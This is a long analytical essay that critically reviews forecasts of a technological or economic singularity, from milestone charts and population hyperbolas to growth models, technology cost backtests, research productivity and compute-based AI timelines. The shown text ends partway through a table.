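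The exponential forecast failed. It predicted five milestones, for 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, had seen none of them. The bell curve predicted the next milestone for 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. That is 14 years after the exponential's first predicted date and ten years before the bell curve's, so the bell curve was slightly closer.

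For the 2025 paper, Modis restricted the list to 14 milestones in human history, starting with fire. He drew on new sources, including 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. The new fit puts the peak at about the present and the next milestone at around 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis repeats this forecast and describes the method as a heuristic.

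Modis's data have no peak, and the decline appears only in the part of the curve he extrapolated. The last five gaps between milestones in the 2026 list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they have shrunk or held steady every time. AI does not have a complexity value yet, because that depends on when the next milestone comes. His series is decent evidence against the most explosive reading of the chart, but weak evidence that change is about to slow down. Both judgments depend heavily on what he counts as a milestone.

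### Whether the list-makers drew the curve

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier doubted that the trends were there at all. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether people were just playing connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), shows how this could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose that someone wants to cover billions of years on one timeline and still include recent events. The natural choice is a timeline marked in powers of ten, with events spread evenly along it. Even spacing on that timeline means that each event is r times as old as the next one, for some constant r. If an event happened t years ago, the next one happened t/r years ago, and the gap between them is

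t − t/r = t × (1 − 1/r).

The gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age, which is the pattern on Kurzweil's chart. This pattern can appear even if progress has not accelerated.

As an example of this selection, the post says that somebody in 1600 could have listed as many earth-shattering events from the previous century as people now list for the twentieth, but a modern writer reduces them to "the Reformation". Modis's list similarly groups the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method into one milestone, but puts the transistor and the Internet in separate ones.

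In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber raised the same doubt about a pattern he had found himself. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) describes this pattern, in which the gaps between the main chapters of human history halve repeatedly over 40,000 years and converge around 2040. But Schmidhuber suggests that individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to each stretch of the past, with the stretches getting exponentially longer the further back they go.

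Modis answers that people don't forget the most important events, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. This addresses forgotten events, but not separate events that get lumped into one milestone. Old lists of milestones would make a better test. If lists written in 1900 bunch up just before 1900, the bunching comes from the writer's position in time.

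### A very regular curve

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in history, took the charts more seriously than Lanier did but disagreed with Kurzweil about their meaning. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate (a gap of 50 years is a rate of 0.02 milestones a year) and found that Modis's list closely follows

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

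In the version of the analysis in Korotayev (2025), *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029 explains 99.9% of the variation in Kurzweil's data, while an exponential in calendar time explains only 28%. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, which is wrong on his own data.

Korotayev then repeated the fit on a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and shared none of his sources. The two lists differ a lot, especially between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans, but Panov's gives nearly the same formula, with a numerator of 1.886 and a singularity date of 2027. Korotayev had many complaints about how the milestones were selected and dated, but this match persuaded him that the pattern is real.

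The match is striking, but it doesn't rule out the blog post's explanation, because a list spread evenly over a powers-of-ten timeline also produces a hyperbola. Korotayev's 2.054 means that each milestone is about half as far from 2029 as the one before. Two people who compiled their lists at about the same time, with the same habit of giving more room to the recent past, could easily arrive at similar formulas from different books. The 99.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because the rates span eight powers of ten and a curve scores well if it gets only the order of magnitude right.

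Korotayev reads the singular date of 2029 as a sign of an inflection, after which the pace of change falls, and doesn't expect anything to become infinite then. He thinks the slowdown began decades ago. World population followed a similar hyperbola, with a singular date of 2027, until growth began to slow in the early 1970s. Taken literally, his formula predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024 after the Internet, but Modis counts only one since the Internet milestone in 1995. The hyperbola seems to be breaking down, but the milestone fit can't show a slowdown. The evidence for that comes from the comparison with population and from other economic and technical trends.

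### Kurzweil's replies

The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart and wondered why the Singularity wasn't already imminent. Kurzweil replied in an email, published in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot. He is right, because an axis of years before the present cannot show future dates. He went further in Kurzweil (2006), *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, writing that the only point of these graphs is that there has been acceleration. He said a valid projection needs an ordinary calendar axis, and pointed to a chart with one elsewhere in his book. So the milestone charts, even if free of bias, do not support a ten-year doubling time over the next hundred years.

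In *Appendix L*, which discusses Kurzweil, the historian Michael Bess made the extension look absurd by shrinking the intervals until, after about 27 years, all the technological change of the twentieth century fits into roughly eight hours. He attributes this to exponential trends, but his numbers match a hyperbola, with a first doubling of about 14 years and each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. An exponential rate that doubles every ten years rises only 6.5-fold in 27 years.

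Kurzweil responds that the bell curve describes single technologies. Each approach, or paradigm, grows along an S-curve until it is exhausted, and then a new one takes over. He counts five paradigms in computing, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits, and overall growth continued through the four transitions between them. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow. He argues that technology, unlike rabbits that run out of food in a new habitat, keeps producing better tools for its own next stage and won't approach the limits of matter and energy this century.

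Computing shows that one S-curve can follow another. But the sequence stays exponential only if each new paradigm multiplies performance by at least as much as the last one did in the same time, and four successes in one industry don't guarantee that for technology in general. The reply also doesn't address Modis's main point. Modis accepts that growth comes in successive S-curves and identifies seven of them in the history of complexity. His bell curve describes how often new milestones arrive, and many of those milestones are new paradigms. Saying that a new paradigm always takes over therefore assumes that paradigms won't start to arrive less often, which is the point in dispute.

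### What a year of progress could measure

Kurzweil equates the rate of progress with the rate of paradigm shifts, which he wrote in 2001 took only a few years each. At four years each, 20,000 years of progress would amount to 5,000 paradigm shifts, with one every 34 hours by 2100. It is hard to imagine what would count as a paradigm shift if it lasted only 34 hours.

Computing power per dollar is easier to measure, but the answer depends heavily on the unit. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing power doubles about 163 times between 2000 and 2100. It was doubling 0.83 times a year in 2000, so if every doubling counts as the same amount of progress, the century contains about 196 years of progress at the 2000 rate. If progress is measured by the number of calculations per second added, the figure is about 10⁴⁹ years. Kurzweil uses the second kind of unit when he notes that it took ninety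 years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and that the industry now adds that much every day. Productivity is a third possible unit, and there is nothing like a doubling every decade in productivity statistics.

Kurzweil also tells a story that suggests a more practical way to measure progress. A Nobel prizewinner on a panel said that nobody would see self-replicating nanoengineered entities for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they were about a hundred years of progress away at the current rate, but concluded that they would take 25 calendar years. By this measure, a year of progress is whatever experts think would happen in a year at the present pace, so anyone can collect such estimates and wait to see how long the inventions take. The method works only if the experts assume a constant pace. If the panellist had already allowed for faster progress, Kurzweil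 counted the acceleration twice.

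## Growth curves fitted to the long history of population and output

World population is a better quantity to extrapolate than Kurzweil's milestones, because nobody argues about the unit. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a population curve in *Science* that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

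N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost a plain hyperbola, on which each doubling takes about half of the time left. They gave the final date a margin of error of five and a half years. They were at least partly joking (they wrote that our descendants would not starve but would be squeezed to death), but they also recommended cutting the average family to a little over two children.

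### When the population curve failed

The table compares the curve with the population figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), which end in 2019.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.6 (2019) |

For three decades the actual population was ahead of the curve. Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, and Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. According to Roodman's figures, the curve overtook the actual population at about that time.

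The population's growth rate had fallen below the curve's about twenty years earlier. In the 1960s the population grew by 1.9% a year and the curve by 1.6%. In the 1970s the population's growth slowed to 1.8% while the curve's rose to 1.9%, and the gap has widened since. Because the population started out ahead of the curve, anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing well until the 1990s. The margin of error measures how precisely the old estimates determine the curve's final date, and doesn't account for the possibility that the population stops following the curve.

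People had fewer children as they got richer. The average number of children per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, while output per person, on Roodman's figures, rose 3.5-fold between 1960 and 2019. Scarcity is therefore a poor explanation of why the model went wrong, although a blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, suggests that the model's mistake was to ignore finite resources.

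### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that population follows a hyperbola because people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into an economic model based on the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

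Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A · p^α, where α is less than 1, so extra people lower the income per person. Kremer then makes two assumptions:

- Population grows until income per person has fallen to a fixed subsistence level. This makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If 1 − α is a third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
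- Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. The growth rate of technology is therefore g · p, where g is research productivity per person.

Putting these together gives

growth rate of population = g · p / (1 − α).

A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, which makes the curve a hyperbola.

The loop can continue even if new ideas get harder to find. In one extreme case that Kremer considers, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of population is then proportional to roughly p^(2/3), and the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

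In Kremer's data, annual population growth rises from 0.0045% around 10,000 BC to 2% in the 1960s. That fits the model, but it is weak evidence because many other things also rose over the same period. Kremer's comparison of societies that had no technological contact with each other is more convincing. He found that those that started with larger populations had faster growth in both technology and population.

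### How the loop broke, and how AI could restore it

The second half of the loop, from more output to more people, stopped working in the demographic transition, the shift to small families as countries grow rich. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy and finds a nearly straight line on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century. The essay puts the end of this trend at 1960. Since then, better technology has mostly raised living standards instead of the number of potential inventors.

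*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* discusses the growth models that its author finds most plausible. In these models, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. The models therefore predict faster-than-exponential growth whenever more output leads to more people, but not that growth should have sped up since 1880.

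Steady modern growth is still somewhat puzzling. According to Roodman, American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate. He argues that theory explains acceleration more easily than it explains two centuries of constant growth.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that over the last 10,000 years labour, capital and technology could all accumulate, so extra output led to more of each. Rich societies no longer turn extra output into more people, but if AI systems could replace researchers, these societies could turn it into more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Davidson asks how likely this is to bring "explosive growth", which he defines as more than 30% a year, by 2100. The history of population helps to show what might happen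 if AI could replace researchers, but not when AI will be able to.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that history looks less like one accelerating curve than like a few exponential ones, each much steeper than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three growth modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry, to world output since two million BC. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Roodman's output series, which is newer than the one Hanson used, gives a rough idea of the doubling times:

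| Mode | Period measured | Growth in output | Average doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 1,000,000 to 10,000 BC | 32 times | 200,000 years |
| Farming | 5000 BC to AD 1500 | 136 times | 920 years |
| Industry | 1950 to 2019 | 14 times | 18 years |

Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) puts the economy's present doubling time at 15 years. He suggested that the economy might switch to a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In his 2000 revision of the paper, Hanson expected the new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. Another hundredfold speed-up from 15 years would give a doubling time of 55 days.

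The timing of the next growth mode is much less certain than its speed. One way to estimate the timing is to assume that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next begins. On Roodman's figures, output grew 460-fold between 10,000 BC and 1820, and another 99-fold by 2019. If industry matches farming's 460-fold growth, the next mode should begin around 2060. If it matches the hunting mode's 32-fold growth since a million BC, the next mode should have begun in 1986. With only two completed modes, there is no good way to choose between these dates. Hanson's estimates varied too. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), his essay modelling the supply and demand of investment, put the shift about a century and a half away. Four days later, he posted the 50-year estimate.

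### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, went back to a single curve but added chance. Informally, his model is

growth rate of output = s · Y^B + δ + a random shock,

where Y is gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), s sets the overall speed and δ is a small allowance for decay. B is Sandberg's φ minus 1, so growth is exponential if B is 0 and, without the shocks, reaches infinity at a finite date if B is above 0. Von Foerster's curve has a B of about 1. Because each shock changes Y, it also changes all later growth, so the model produces a range of possible histories instead of one line.

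Roodman's preferred version starts in 10,000 BC and uses one observation per decade after 1950. It gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations, and the estimated chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Starting the data in a million BC moves the median date to 2041, or to 2060 if he also uses annual data after 1950.

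He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. The model leaves out limits on energy and resources, as well as people's decisions about how much to invest. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources and output collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than its recent record suggests. Output could rise or fall sharply, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a large rise.

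The model fits poorly in recent decades, which matter most for the date it predicts. World output grew by 4.9% a year in the 1960s, 3.8% in the 1970s and 3.0% in the 1980s, and the rate was still only 3.5% in the 2010s. Roodman checked where each observation fell in the range the model predicted for it, and found that the positions have dropped steadily since 1960. He acknowledges that this pattern violates his assumption that shocks are independent. Under that assumption, the model can only attribute decades of slower growth than it predicted to chance.

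It also expects the bad luck to end at once. Ignoring the shocks and the small decay term, an economy that grows at rate g reaches infinity after

1 / (B × g) years.

At 2019's level of output, the fitted equation gives a growth rate of about 7.1%, and output then reaches infinity in about 2045, close to Roodman's median. The actual rate was about half that. Starting from 3.5% with the same B moves the date to 2071.

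One of Roodman's robustness checks also serves as a small backtest. When he ended his preferred series in 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the median 16 years later, to 2047. With an older output series by the economist Brad De Long, also ended in 2000, the median was 2022.

### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that the early data are largely guesswork and that a few separate accelerations fit them about as well as one smooth curve does.

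Roodman's description of his sources supports the first point. Historians of population have copied and adjusted each other's figures, so the agreement between those figures is little evidence that they are accurate. One database that he cites gives an uncertainty of 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. The output figures are even less reliable. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and $467 in AD 1, and assumes that income rose with population in between. Output grew 49-fold over that period and population grew 42-fold, so the ancient part of the output series is essentially a population series with a small adjustment. The method also makes average income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. De Long's series, which Hanson used, also infers early incomes from population growth.

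Kremer's table shows why the second point is plausible. Population grew from 7 million in 4000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, an average of 0.08% a year. Over the next thousand years it grew by only 0.04% a year. If growth had been hyperbolic, it would have been much faster in that millennium than before, because there were so many more people. Most of the acceleration came with farming and after 1500, which looks more like Hanson's modes than a smooth curve.

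Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1. He thinks it matters more whether B is above 0, since any positive value still leads to a singularity. He is right mathematically, and his own estimate of 0.55 doesn't depend on B being 1. He had also tested how errors in the early data would affect his results by raising or lowering the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 and later ones by less. The median projected date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This is reassuring if the ancient estimates are all too high or all too low, but it doesn't settle whether growth came in separate bursts, because such gradual adjustments leave any bursts in place.

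Roodman also notes that a series of ever-faster modes like Hanson's would end in a singularity too. But a smooth curve implies that acceleration is normal, whereas separate modes imply that growth can stay exponential for a long time until something new speeds it up. If the second view is right, a forecaster needs to know what the new thing is and when it will arrive, and can't get either from the curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair.

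On both views, growth has sped up enormously before. The doubling time of the world economy fell from about 900 years to under 20, so a century and a half of fairly steady growth in the richest countries is weak evidence that growth can't speed up again. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* uses the model to make this point to people who call transformative AI unprecedented, but advises against using it to predict when such AI will arrive. That advice seems right, because the model's date relies on a trend that output has been falling behind for half a century. Modern productivity may not even be growing exponentially, since *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that it rises by roughly constant amounts.

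## Tests of whether technological trends persist and accelerate

Anyone who predicts when superintelligence will arrive by extending a growth curve assumes that exponential trends in technology usually continue. Claims that progress will be compressed into less time are true only if the overall pace of technological change also speeds up. Researchers have tested the first assumption using the costs of dozens of technologies, and economists have tested the second using statistics on research spending and productivity.

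### Backtests on dozens of technologies

A backtest gives a forecasting method only the data up to some past year, then compares its forecasts with what happened next. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) backtested several formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They took each year in turn as the starting point, fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year, which produced 37,745 forecast errors.

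Two of the formulas matter most here. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of one unit falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost = B · e^(−mt).

Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost depends on x, the total number of units ever produced:

cost = B · x^(−w).

Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same percentage, usually on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things.

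Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law came very close because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production is x = A · e^(gt), Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. For example, if cumulative production grows by 30% a year and w is a third, the cost falls by about 10% a year under either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

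The errors were moderate. With the coefficients Nagy and colleagues fitted, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. They also tried a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that combines time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well.

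### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also forecasts its own errors. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A bad year permanently raises the path, whereas a cost that scatters around a fixed trend line would soon return to it. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's y plus μτ. If the forecaster estimated μ from m yearly changes, the variance of the error is about

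K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in estimating μ, the trend's slope, and it is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the record. In a 20-year forecast based on five years of data, most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the estimate of the slope.

Farmer and Lafond backtested their formula on 53 technologies. They estimated each technology's drift from five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than they would if each year were independent. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to account for this and chose its value to match the errors.

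Their example is the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. The middle forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−1) = $0.30. The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29, and the correction for runs raises it to 0.53. The standard deviation is then 0.73, so the 95% interval extends two standard deviations, or a factor of 4.3, in either direction, from $0.07 to $1.29.

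Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 module cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. That is a good result for a forecast published years in advance, but the test was undemanding, since the price could have risen by half and stayed inside the interval.

For dating an event, the error in years matters more than the error in price. Dividing the price error by the drift roughly converts it to years. The table gives results from the same method for four of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, using a price level that the trend reaches in ten years.

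| Technology | Yearly fall in price | 95% range for the price in ten years | Same range in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 1.2 times either way | ± 9 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 4.3 times either way | ± 15 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 40 times either way | ± 8 |
| Transistors | 39% | 10 times either way | ± 5 |

Prices are much harder to predict for fast-improving technologies, but faster improvement also makes up for a given shortfall sooner. If extrapolating a steady hardware trend puts a threshold ten years away, the predicted date could easily be wrong by five to eight years, even if the forecaster has nearly four decades of data and knows the threshold exactly.

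### Which technologies get into the data

These error estimates are probably too small for a technology chosen in advance. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen. That is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they applied the filter to each complete series, including the years the method was supposed to forecast. A forecaster in 1960 would not have had that later data. The filter may therefore have removed some technologies that got cheaper for six years and then stalled.

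The way the data were collected adds to the selection problem. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, and products that fail early rarely have such a record. The chemical series that Farmer and Lafond took from a 1972 book also stop before the oil shock of 1973. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their test on random halves of the sample, but those halves have the same selection bias as the full sample.

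People who forecast superintelligence choose to extrapolate computer speed because it has grown steadily, and they don't extrapolate quantities that stalled.

Trend forecasts still have some use despite selection, and expert forecasts have problems too. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which both experts and trend methods tended to underestimate progress. It also describes a fit of Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 whose prediction intervals covered all the data for the next four years.

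### Steady trends and accelerating ones

The same backtest also bears on acceleration. If each technology's rate of improvement doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims for technical progress as a whole, 20 years would bring about 43 years of progress at the starting rate. A constant-rate forecast would predict only 20, so long-range forecasts would be far too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that progress was slightly slower than forecast. The typical technology in their sample was not accelerating, even though the selection favoured successful technologies. They note that computing is an exception over long periods.

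Under Moore's law, the fall in cost depends only on time, whereas under Wright's law it depends on production, so progress would accelerate if production built up faster and slow if production levelled off. The data can't distinguish the two laws while production grows exponentially, but solar power can't keep growing that way indefinitely. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment. They call the choice of method an open question.

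None of this rules out acceleration in technology as a whole, because new technologies could improve faster than the ones they replace. Measuring overall acceleration requires broader data.

### What it costs to keep a trend going

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured how much research it takes to keep an exponential trend going. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), they start from an identity:

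growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so money spent on laboratories counts too. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number.

Chip density has kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the research effort behind it is more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. Research productivity has therefore fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At today's productivity, it would take the number of researchers from the early 1970s about 36 years to double chip density once.

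Like chips, medicine and the yields of major crops need ever more research spending to keep improving, according to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites a 41-fold fall in research productivity across the American economy since the 1930s, about 5% a year.

A fall of that size is compatible with steady exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues conclude that growth continued because research effort rose enough to offset the decline. But their identity also implies that accelerating growth would take much more effort. For the growth rate to double every decade, it must rise by about 7% a year. If research productivity falls by 5% a year, effort must grow by about 12% a year, doubling roughly every six years. Even that is probably too little, because faster progress would use up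 the easier ideas sooner. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast for a century, so the claim can hold only if research productivity becomes much higher or there is a new source of researchers, such as AI.

Whether ideas are getting "harder" to find depends on how progress is measured. A comment in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls constant exponential growth an odd baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times denser, so the latest doubling added millions of times as much density as a doubling in the early 1970s. Measured by density added, each researcher achieves far more than before. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but exponential forecasts assume a constant percentage growth rate, and the objection doesn't change how much research effort it takes to maintain one.

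Other critics dispute the finding itself. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists their arguments: ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, the measurements are flawed, or new technology is becoming less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. It adds that these explanations have attracted criticism of their own. The evidence on disruption comes mainly from the CD index, which measures whether later work cites a paper or patent without citing what came before it. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists a 2017 study of 2.9 million American patents that found a decline between 1977 and 2005. *Below the Surface* reports falls of about 90% for papers from 1945 to 2010 and 80% for patents from 1980 to 2010, but also cites several challenges to the index. I would put more weight on the chip figures,

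 which rest on a product with a clear measure of progress.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Fast progress in one technology does not necessarily speed up the whole economy, and wind power is a small-scale example of why. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the price of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

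Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether computing could make economic growth rise without bound. His answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, a 10% fall in the relative price of computing raises its relative use by about 12.5%, so computing's share of spending rises. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks as computers get cheaper, and further progress in computing eventually adds little to growth.

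The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. A simplified calculation shows how. Let s be capital's share of income. If the amount of capital grows as fast as output, at rate g, then

g = s × (10% + g), so g = 10% × s / (1 − s).

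Growth is 5% a year when s is a third, 10% when it is a half and 30% when it is three quarters, and it rises without limit as s approaches 1.

Nordhaus looked for signs of this process in American data, and four of his six tests failed. Productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up, according to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, which covered an earlier version of his work, reports that the capital stock was not rising rapidly relative to output and that the price of investment goods was not falling at an accelerating rate relative to wages. In the two tests that passed, capital's share of income rose modestly and information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock.

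The prediction of accelerating growth also failed a test based on consumer spending. In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus compared price changes with spending across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending, so consumers were not shifting their budgets towards the fastest-improving goods.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a version of these tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and drops three, two because they are hard to measure and the capital-to-output ratio because a singularity could push it either way. With nine new or more detailed indicators, the results on 1 July 2026 were:

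| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of fixed assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; computing equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

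The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". Its method is fairly favorable to the singularity hypothesis because it compares recent values with the range expected if each indicator's trend had gone flat in 2010. A series can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as it did before, and both of the strong indicators rose this way. The measures of growth itself are all neutral.

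### Whether the statistics could hide an acceleration

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, so it is the usual economy-wide measure of technical progress. If it had grown by 1% in 2001 and its growth rate had doubled every decade, it would be growing by 5.7% a year in 2026. The level of productivity would have risen by 96% over those 25 years, compared with 28% at a steady 1%. The Stanford lab finds no break from recent levels. The mismatch with a doubling growth rate is worse over a longer period, because American output per person has grown fairly steadily for two centuries.

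Official figures miss some of the progress in free online services and in products such as televisions, whose quality has improved enormously. But only a growing error could hide an acceleration. In the example above, the statistics would have to miss 4.7 percentage points of growth in 2026 after missing none in 2001, and the gap would have to keep widening. Nordhaus included uncounted productivity growth among his indicators for this reason. The Stanford lab plans to add a measure of it.

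Productivity figures may also lag behind a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, because companies need time to reorganise around it. This is a reasonable defence of AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in only 5.7% of American work hours by mid-2025. Making those hours 30% more productive would raise overall labour productivity by just 1.7%. Some economists already see an effect. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), inferred a large contribution from AI because output in information and communication industries was rising while employment fell.

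A lag is a much weaker defense of Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He held that this acceleration was under way throughout the twentieth century, long before generative AI. If productivity followed it with a fixed delay of 20 years, productivity's growth rate would still double every ten years, just 20 years later.

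## Forecasts from the compute needed to train AI systems

A computer just fast enough to run a brain-sized network is far too slow to train one. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra therefore changed the threshold to the point when a developer could afford the compute to train a model with roughly a brain's abilities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model.

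Her report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. She defines this as a model that, once many copies are running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do that without being superintelligent, so superintelligence might come later than the dates she forecasts.

### The biological anchors

Nobody knows how much compute a transformative model needs, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount is enough. She made six guesses at how much compute it took to "train" a brain, called them biological anchors, and weighted them by plausibility. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) and assume 2020 algorithms.

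| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
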